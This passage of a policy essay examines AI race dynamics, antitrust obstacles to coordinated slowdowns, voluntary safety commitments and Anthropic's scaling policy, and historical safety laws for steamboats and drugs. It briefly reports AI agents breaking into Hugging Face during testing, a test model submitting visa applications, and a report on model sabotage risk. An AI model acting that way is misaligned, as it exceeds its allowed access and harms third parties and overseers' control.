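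That confidence depends on seeing what the rival is doing. If a firm can develop a system privately for long enough, it can build a lead before the other firm reacts, and the firms won't keep to the safe pace unless the risk is very high. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten this period of secrecy. Information was harmful in the 2013 model because teams chose their safety level only once, so learning that a rival was close could only make them hurry. Firms that can keep adjusting their speed can also use information to check that a rival is holding back.

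There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but increased the risk of a personal setback if the player won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. These two patterns are suggestive at best, because they come from exploratory analysis after the main planned tests found nothing, and the participants weren't running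 companies.

In most of these race models, the main threat is a disaster that would harm the competitors themselves. This fits a catastrophe better than a leak of a plumber's bank details, where the developer might lose almost nothing. The models may therefore overestimate how readily companies would slow down to prevent smaller accidents.

### When competition favours control

One objection is that customers may want control, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued about error-prone AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) partly supports this with a formal analysis in which one provider supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in their chatbots. An agency suffers when its chatbot gives bad legal advice, so one with fewer such accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. Competition generally leads the agencies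 to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits.

The provider may invest too little, however, because its fees don't capture all the benefit of a safer model. This affects controllability because the original developer makes many of the basic design decisions, and a travel agency can't easily add a reliable way to stop somebody else's system. In Tsoy's analysis, which covers routine errors but not catastrophes, a legal minimum level of safety increases investment, although a strict one reduces profits and might drive the provider out of the market. Customers also have little reason to pay extra for controls that mainly prevent harm to others.

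Competition can delay a release as well as rush it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may wait for a rival to go first so that they can learn from its experience. They also find that a race to release too early is more likely when firms' technologies are more alike, which is worrying if the leading companies are all building similar language-model agents.

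Another objection is that a company with a big enough lead can be careful without being overtaken. The 2013 model supports this. Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To draw level, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The two options are equally good when s = Δ/e, so the leader can choose that level of safety without giving its rival a reason to overtake. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.1, while a lead of 0.8 allows 0.8. Similarly, A could build in controls if its customers were so loyal that a careless B could win fewer than 5 of A's 50.

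But a company has to get that lead first, probably by racing, and then be willing to use it to improve safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader whose capability is already far ahead of safety never slows down, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is the best choice, arguing that the benefits may be exaggerated and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. In the two-firm example, the dilemma disappears if each firm's own expected loss from skipping control is above 25 instead of 15. Executives therefore have good reason to check their estimates. But the company with the most optimistic estimate has the most reason to race, and the others then have to respond.

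### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

A and B would each gain 5 from an agreement to build controls. Some AI executives have said something similar about slowing down, which is one sacrifice a company can make for control. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men and presents a model in which every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop. Anthropic has dropped an earlier promise to pause.

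On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing development. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly supported the proposal the same day. Huamani reports that six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies, alleging that they had made an illegal agreement.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, such as price fixing. Like price fixing, an agreement between A and B to build controls would raise their combined profit, in this case from 70 to 80, but it would also spare outsiders an expected loss of 170. The subscribers say that a coordinated slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. They object to competitors who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down on its own or to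 companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. If A builds controls alone, however, it earns 25 while B earns 50. American antitrust law generally requires an agreement, not just similar behaviour, so the case may depend on whether the executives' public statements amount to one.

Amodei had anticipated the problem, and his essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. He is right about much of that work, since OpenAI needs nobody's permission to monitor its own agents properly. But A and B would need to promise each other to hold back a product, which is legally riskier.

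Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), but others in Washington were hostile. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* (Law360). The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging", or an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). That article describes a request for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley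 and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse.

The companies may well benefit from an exemption, but that alone doesn't make it a bad idea. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common rules because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. In the two-firm example, the same agreement both increases profits and protects outsiders. Regulators would still have to make sure a safety agreement didn't also cover prices or shut out new competitors.

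An antitrust exemption may not be necessary. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether an agreement to slow down for safety needs special protection. It offered as one possible answer that existing antitrust principles can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller says that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Clearer guidance may be coming, since the Justice Department and the FTC are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

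Even if A and B could lawfully agree to build controls, each would still gain 10 by secretly breaking the agreement. They would also need someone to check what each had built, and a penalty for cheating large enough to outweigh that gain.

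## Have voluntary promises changed how AI is built?

Since 2023, AI companies have made a series of voluntary commitments, which are public safety promises that no law requires and no authority can enforce. If the reasoning about firms A and B is right, a company will keep such a promise while it gives up little by doing so, and drop it once a less careful rival could profit from its restraint. The record mostly fits that prediction, although Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back work at times when no promise obliged them to.

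### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had agreed to eight commitments. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed the following July. The companies agreed to red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour, and to share what they learned about risks. They also agreed to protect their model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. Finally, they promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated images and sound, report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

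Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anybody with a copy can run the model on other computers, where its developer can no longer monitor, correct or switch it off. Of the eight commitments, the one on weights is therefore the most directly relevant to control.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports, and gave a point only where they found enough evidence that the company had done what it promised.

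The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety, and each scored at least 60 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia.

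A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so they could have fulfilled the other seven privately, and a company with good security has reason not to describe it in detail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to guard the weights made little sense for them. The 17 percent figure probably understates the companies' security but is about right as a measure of how much the public can check.

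In other ways the scores may be too generous. A point shows that a company did something it had promised, but it might have done so anyway. OpenAI, for example, had described outside experts' red-teaming of GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it signed. Companies that signed early tended to score higher, but the first group included most of the leading developers, which already had safety teams and the money to pay for them. To isolate the promise's effect, researchers would need to compare the signatories with similar companies that hadn't signed, and few exist. As a partial remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish a report of what it changed six months after signing.

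Some of the wording was also very vague. One indicator is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, which any company would probably say it does. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had reached it.

Later events showed that a high score is weak evidence of control. OpenAI had the best overall score in the study, and the red-teaming commitment covered hacking ability and the control of autonomous systems. Yet OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the kind of testing it had promised to do, and the commitment didn't cover how to keep a test from harming other people. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the break-in, and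 that its executives had pushed for faster testing.

### Anthropic's if-then promises

Anthropic had meanwhile made more precise promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy is a safety framework, a document in which a developer publicly states which risks it tests for and which safeguards it will apply. It consisted largely of if-then promises. For example, if a model became capable enough at biology to help somebody make a weapon, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights. The developer of the invoice agent could similarly promise that if the agent proved able to open bank accounts unaided, the company would not sell it until it had a stop control that the agent couldn't alter.

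A promise to add safeguards when a danger appears requires no action until then, and people who disagree about how soon that will happen can still agree on what to do when it does. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it didn't yet know what much more capable models would require.

Anthropic hoped the policy would make its own staff treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching new models, and that rivals would adopt similar policies. It also expected the thresholds to help other companies and governments agree on when to act. Some of the later safeguards looked too hard for any company to achieve alone, and Anthropic hoped that by the time it needed those safeguards, governments would see the danger and help.

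Anthropic (2026) gave a mixed verdict on these hopes when it announced version 3.0 of the policy. It said the policy had a real effect on its own staff. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it built classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. These are separate AI filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into use in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies added their own filters to block help with weapons.

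Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own policy, but outsiders can check much of this. The rival frameworks are public, and anyone can test whether a filter refuses a dangerous request. How much credit the policy deserves is harder to judge, because each of these companies also had its own reasons to avoid helping a terrorist. The filters were also commercially easy to accept, since they block requests that very few paying customers make, such as for help making nerve gas. And they guard against misuse but do little to help a person stop an agent that has gone wrong.

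In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses in keeping its smaller promises, according to the policy's public history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out standard techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. In one subject, the tests hadn't been designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy called for, which was meant to give warning before a model reached a dangerous level.

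Anthropic could report missing a testing deadline by three days because its policy set a precise one. The 2023 White House commitments contained hardly any deadlines. But Anthropic dealt with some of its lapses by relaxing the rule. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would prevent rushed and lower-quality work, and it rewrote the policy to acknowledge that its methods couldn't give confident predictions about the safety margin. Both changes may have been sensible, but they show how a company that writes its own rules can return to compliance by changing them.

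Another revision is harder to defend. Until May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. On 14 May, Anthropic widened the exclusion to cover sophisticated insiders generally and all insiders compromised by a state. The company called this a minor revision, but employees are among the people best placed to copy a model's weights, and the change came shortly before the ASL-3 safeguards took effect that month.

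### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

In the earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if it couldn't provide the required safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise.

Anthropic said one problem was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available before such studies finished. In doubtful cases the company applied the safeguards anyway, but it could hardly persuade rivals and governments to do the same when it was unsure of the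 risk itself.

Anthropic also said that some safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged that securing model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped for such help, but government had moved slowly and, in Anthropic's view, US policymakers had come to care more about competitiveness and growth.

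The new policy therefore has two lists, one of safeguards that Anthropic plans to apply whatever other companies do, and one of safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Firm A faces a similar choice, since it might build some controls even if B skipped them, and others only if B built them too. Anthropic also began publishing a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding and grades itself on. It promised a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers its models pose and the safeguards in place, which outside experts must review in certain circumstances.

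The policy's defenders see these changes as honest and routine. They argue that if Anthropic had paused alone, its customers could have gone to less careful companies, and the world would have been no safer. Anthropic says it considered keeping the promise on paper by defining ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose. The public may also learn more from a regular report with outside review than from a promise to stop in circumstances that nobody could define.

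Critics can answer that a promise to pause is useful only when safeguards aren't ready and rivals are pressing ahead. Anthropic dropped its promise as those conditions approached. Rivals were competing hard in 2023 too, and the company could have foreseen that governments might not help. Anthropic also judged for itself whether its models had crossed its thresholds. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. But it did publish a report on the risk that the model would sabotage people's work, as it had promised when it released the previous model.

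The defenders are probably right that a pause by one company would have achieved little. But the critics have a strong point that the reversal made later promises less valuable. After February, a rival considering whether to slow down, or a legislator considering whether a law was necessary, could no longer count on at least one leading company to stop at a certain point. They had also seen that a company could withdraw such a promise before anybody had a chance to hold the company to it.

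Anthropic revised the policy three more times in the next few months. In version 3.1, in April, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. Version 3.2 gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request external review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May and was still in force in July, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. None of the changes Anthropic lists for these versions restored the duty to pause.

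The nonbinding goals have fared better. By 2 April, five weeks after publishing the roadmap, Anthropic had met two of them. One was to launch ambitious research projects on information security. Launching a project is much easier than making it succeed, and Anthropic sensibly replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

### The accord of September 2026

The next promises came two months after the Hugging Face break-in. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety at the White House, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign this one.

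The accord has more to do with control than the 2023 commitments did. Each company agreed to adopt internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to prevent models from hacking into systems. An independent external auditor would assess whether the controls worked, and a board committee would then read the internal and external auditors' reports. If OpenAI had followed these steps properly in the spring of 2026, someone with the power to stop the test might have understood the warning signs in time.

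The government announced no way to enforce any of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the American public bears the consequences of the developers' unsafe decisions. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, presented the accord as a first step and told reporters it wasn't "the only thing we will ever do".

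In early October Trump named four officials to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. An incident at Anthropic prompted its first action. A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Without legal powers, it may struggle to act against a company that doesn't report an incident.

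The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the White House published deadlines that the six companies had agreed with the task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting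 of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

These dates let outsiders check at least part of the accord. In January a journalist can ask Meta to name its auditor, and even a failure to answer would be informative. But Stan points out that the companies' promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no set finish date. A company that hired an auditor on 30 December and received the first report in 2029 would have met the deadline. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so it could set a low standard, meet it and have an auditor confirm that.

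### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic held back a model nine months after it dropped its promise to do so. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

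OpenAI had also held back. Rugaber and colleagues report that it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the accord, and that Sam Altman said pacing its progress sometimes meant not training a model. So companies will accept some delay without a law or even a prior promise. This is a better outcome than the two-firm example would predict, although both companies were under close public scrutiny and neither had said it would stop for long.

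The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. That is about 5 to 7 percent of the length of the delay.

Delaying one training run stops only part of a company's progress, which helps explain the gap between six weeks and three days. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in smaller experiments, so the run that starts in January may be better than the one that would have started in November. The computers reserved for that run can do other work in the meantime. Other companies can also carry on, and any of them might reach a dangerous capability first.

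The estimate comes from a model of future progress, so nobody can check it against events yet. It also measures only how much later the danger arrives, whereas Amodei's stated purpose was to be better prepared for it. If Anthropic's engineers spend the six weeks fixing a flaw that would let an agent reach the company's own servers, the delay could be well worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. It will have achieved very little if they spend the time mostly on making the next model more capable. The public will find it hard to tell which happened unless Anthropic or the independent evaluators now working inside the company say what was fixed.

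### Did the promises lead to laws or delay them?

Companies have mostly kept promises that were specific, easy to check and required little sacrifice, such as publishing a framework or a report on a particular model. The size of the sacrifice seems to matter most. Anthropic's promise to pause was fairly specific and easy to check, since everybody would have noticed if it had stopped releasing models, but pausing could have lost the company its place among the leaders. Specific, checkable promises also help because a company that abandons one has to break or rewrite it in public. The 2023 promise to protect model weights is harder to check, and nobody can say with confidence whether the companies kept it.

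Anthropic makes the best argument that voluntary promises prepared the way for laws. It says the principles behind its policy and similar ones informed early rules in California, New York and the European Union, which require developers of the most capable models to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. This is plausible because lawmakers could require what several large companies were already doing, and those companies could hardly call it unworkable.

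In Washington, the promises have looked more like a substitute for law. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulations on the same issues took effect. More than three years later, the companies returned to the White House to sign another voluntary document. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, but on the day of the signing Trump promised never to stifle the technology. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

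The accord is not to blame for the lack of a federal law, because Congress was at an impasse before the accord existed. Duball describes it as a stopgap during that impasse. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that advances in the technology had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. Trump opposed federal legislation anyway. But the accord may make his position easier to defend, because he can now point to auditors and deadlines when voters ask what he is doing about AI.

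Voluntary promises seem to have helped lawmakers who already wanted to act and given the others a reason to wait. They also influenced which rules came first. Companies had shown that publishing a safety framework was feasible, and several governments now require one, but no company had shown that stopping development was feasible. If a law requires a framework but lets the developer decide its contents, the developer can replace it with a weaker one, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

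## How did steamboats, medicines, cars and aircraft become safer?

Congress passed a similarly loose law in 1838. It required inspectors to certify that steamboat boilers were sound, but didn't define "sound". This was the first US federal safety regulation, and Congress had to rewrite it twice. Writers on AI use the histories of steamboats, medicines, cars and aircraft to argue both for and against laws. Most of these products were already getting safer, so a fall in deaths after a law doesn't show that the law caused it.

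### Steamboats

The steamboat Moselle held the record for the run between Cincinnati and St Louis. On 25 April 1838, just after it left the bank near Cincinnati, all four of its boilers exploded, killing about 150 people. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article on lessons for AI regulation, describes the graphic newspaper reports and public outrage that followed. Ten weeks after the explosion, Congress passed its *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*.

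Under the Act, a local judge appointed an inspector when a boat's owner or captain asked for one. The owner or captain paid the inspector $5 for an "opinion" on whether the boilers were sound, which the inspector could give without testing them. The Act also treated any explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, write that some inspections were fraudulent and many of the others were careless. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

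But boats were becoming safer anyway. Langlois and colleagues estimated how far passengers and crews travelled on the western rivers each year, and divided the number of boiler explosions by that distance. The rate fell by 90 percent, from about 80 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825 to about 8 in 1852, before Congress had passed any effective law.

Much of the credit belongs to mechanics and boilermakers who made small improvements year after year. One of the most important was the "doctor pump". Older pumps ran off the engine's main shaft, so they stopped feeding water to the boilers whenever the boat stopped, while the fires kept burning. The water level dropped, the exposed metal weakened, and boats tended to blow up at or near the dock. The doctor pump, which kept working when the boat stopped, came into wide use shortly before 1852. Clearer water gauges and stronger boiler ends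 arrived at about the same time.

The government also contributed to this progress. After an explosion on the Helen McGregor killed some 60 people in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that the water inside was turning into explosive hydrogen. Few people on the rivers read the results, because the Institute printed only 500 separate copies. In 1849 the Patent Office reprinted long extracts in a report with a run of 10,000. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this kind of research may have done more for safety than the regulations.

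The second law followed another disaster. On 28 July 1852, the Henry Clay was racing a rival, the Armenia, down the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats when it caught fire. At least 70 people died. Poughkeepsie Public Library's *A dark gloomy day for Pokepsie* counts 19 earlier steamboat fires and wrecks that year, with over 350 deaths. Thirty-three days after the fire, Congress replaced the inspector's opinion with a performance rule. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure well above its working level. A high-pressure boiler rated for 110 pounds per square inch, the most the Act allowed, had to withstand 165. The Act also required safety devices, a reliable supply of water to the boilers whether or not the boat was moving, and licences for engineers and pilots.

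Steamboat owners and other businessmen had pushed for the licences. Langlois and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Owners may have wanted the government and the engineers to pay for some of the training. Or, like firms A and B, each owner may have been tempted to hire cheap, unqualified engineers as long as rivals could.

To separate the 1852 Act's effect from the existing trend, Langlois and colleagues modelled the logarithm of the explosion rate using time, the age of the boats, how crowded they were, and whether the Act was in force. The coefficient for the Act was −1.049. Since e^−1.049 is about 0.35, the Act's estimated effect was a 65 percent fall in the explosion rate beyond what the other factors explain. The coefficient for deaths implies a fall of 83 percent, although the model fits deaths much less well. A similar test of the 1838 Act found no significant effect.

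They also projected the explosion rate without the Act, assuming the earlier pattern had continued. The projected rate falls from 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853 to 3.7 in 1860, while the actual rate was 2.2 in both years. If the projected rate had kept falling by the same percentage each year, it would have reached 2.2 in about 1864. On these figures, the Act brought that level of safety forward by roughly eleven years.

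The estimate rests on only eight years of data after the Act, and the new pumps and the 1849 report could explain part of the drop. But Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect when they dated the change to 1848 or 1850, which counts against the idea that the change began before the law. The 1852 Act probably saved many lives by speeding up an improvement already under way.

The Steamboat Act of 1852 still depended on local officials to enforce it. On 27 April 1865, a badly repaired boiler exploded on the steamboat *Sultana* near Memphis. The boat was carrying more than 2,400 people, mostly Union soldiers returning home from Confederate prison camps. Its certificate allowed 376 passengers, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Steamboat Act of 1852*. *Boiler Wrecks* puts the death toll at probably more than 1,700, and blames corruption and lax oversight more than any gap in the law.

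In 1871 Congress's *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life* removed local inspectors who lacked the required qualifications and extended licensing to captains and mates. A national official now had to "produce a correct and uniform administration" of the inspection laws, in the words of *Title 52 Steam Vessels*, a later codification. Inspections could still fail badly. In 1904 the General Slocum burned in New York's East River, killing about 1,000 people, weeks after a federal inspector had passed its rotten life preservers. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* is therefore too generous in concluding that steamboat safety didn't need another massive reform once a central agency was in place.

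### Medicines

The first American drug law was mostly a disclosure rule. In the early 1900s manufacturers sold "patent medicines" containing alcohol, heroin or cocaine, often without telling buyers. Reformers had introduced nearly 100 food and drug bills in Congress since 1879, according to *Part I*, a history by the US Food and Drug Administration. Then a series in Collier's magazine attacked the patent-medicine trade, and Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the public with its account of Chicago's meatpacking plants. Congress passed this law, the Food and Drugs Act, in 1906.

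The Act required labels to list any of eleven dangerous ingredients, and it banned false statements. But in 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that this ban didn't cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress banned those claims the next year, but prosecutors had to prove that the manufacturer intended to defraud people. A company could still sell a worthless treatment for cancer if it described the contents accurately, and it didn't have to find out whether a medicine was poisonous.

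By the 1930s the FDA wanted a stronger law, and its staff assembled an exhibition of harmful products that were legal to sell, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. Even so, a bill to replace the 1906 Act stalled in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's *Part II*.

In 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company in Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a drug that worked well against infections. The company's chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting chemical used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, and medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys. The company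 sent out 633 shipments, and more than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

Selling a poisonous medicine was legal. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the agency would have had no power to act. Nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles and, with help from others, recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The company's owner said he felt no responsibility, because he had met a legitimate demand and his staff had made no manufacturing error.

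The deaths revived the stalled bill, and the president signed it in June 1938. Manufacturers now had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. This early form of pre-market approval had a large gap, because a company could start selling the drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days.

In 1960 the FDA gave a new medical officer, Frances Kelsey, an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in dozens of countries were already prescribing, including to pregnant women for morning sickness. The company pressed her constantly to approve it, but she kept refusing because its evidence of safety was inadequate, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, but the FDA linked it to only 17 affected births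 in the United States.

This comparison is some of the best evidence that pre-market approval can prevent a disaster, because American mothers would presumably have taken the drug as readily as mothers elsewhere. But the United States escaped only narrowly, through Kelsey's persistence, and about 20,000 American patients took thalidomide anyway in a trial the FDA barely regulated. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* reports that the company had given the drug to 1,200 doctors without the agency's knowledge.

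Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and exaggerated advertising since 1959. After news of the birth defects, he expanded his bill to include safety measures that the FDA had drafted, and both houses of Congress passed it unanimously in October 1962. The law abolished the 60-day default, so a company could sell a new drug only once the FDA had actively approved it. Companies also had to prove that the drug worked, using well-controlled trials run by qualified experts with patients' informed consent.

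Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, argued that the 1962 law greatly reduced the number of new drugs. He estimated that patients lost much more because effective drugs never reached them than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the law was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all drug purchases. The decline in new drugs began before Congress passed the law, so it is hard to say how much of this the law caused. Peltzman's figure also mostly measures the cost of proving that drugs work, so it is a much weaker argument against the 1938 requirement to show that they are safe.

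Charles Hooper and David Henderson go further in a passage quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, calling the 1962 law a second disaster. They say it would have done little or nothing to prevent the first and has caused deaths for six decades by keeping useful drugs from patients. They are right that Kelsey blocked thalidomide under the old law. But the American babies it harmed were born to women who got the drug before approval, and the 1962 rules on trials covered that route, which the old law had barely regulated.

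### Cars

In 1956 Ford ran a safety campaign that offered seat belts for an extra $9, but the belts didn't give it an advantage over its rivals. Henry Ford II reportedly grumbled about the executive behind the campaign, "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars" (Arbel, 2026, *Catalytic Regulation*). In 1959 Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard and let other carmakers copy it. Volvo became famous for safety, and Arbel uses its success to argue that governments should reward AI companies for safety, for example through tax credits and prizes.

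Volvo shows that a company can make money from safety, but it was a small manufacturer with a particular kind of customer. Most of its competitors didn't copy the three-point belt until much later, though American companies made simpler lap belts standard in the front starting with the 1964 models, after Wisconsin and several other states had begun requiring them.

Cars had been killing people at a high rate for decades without causing the outcry that followed the Moselle. In the mid-1920s, American roads had about 18 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles. Boiler explosions in 1850 killed about 16 people per 100 million person-miles, so the two risks were roughly similar, although the units differ. But most car crashes kill one or two people, and people tended to blame the driver.

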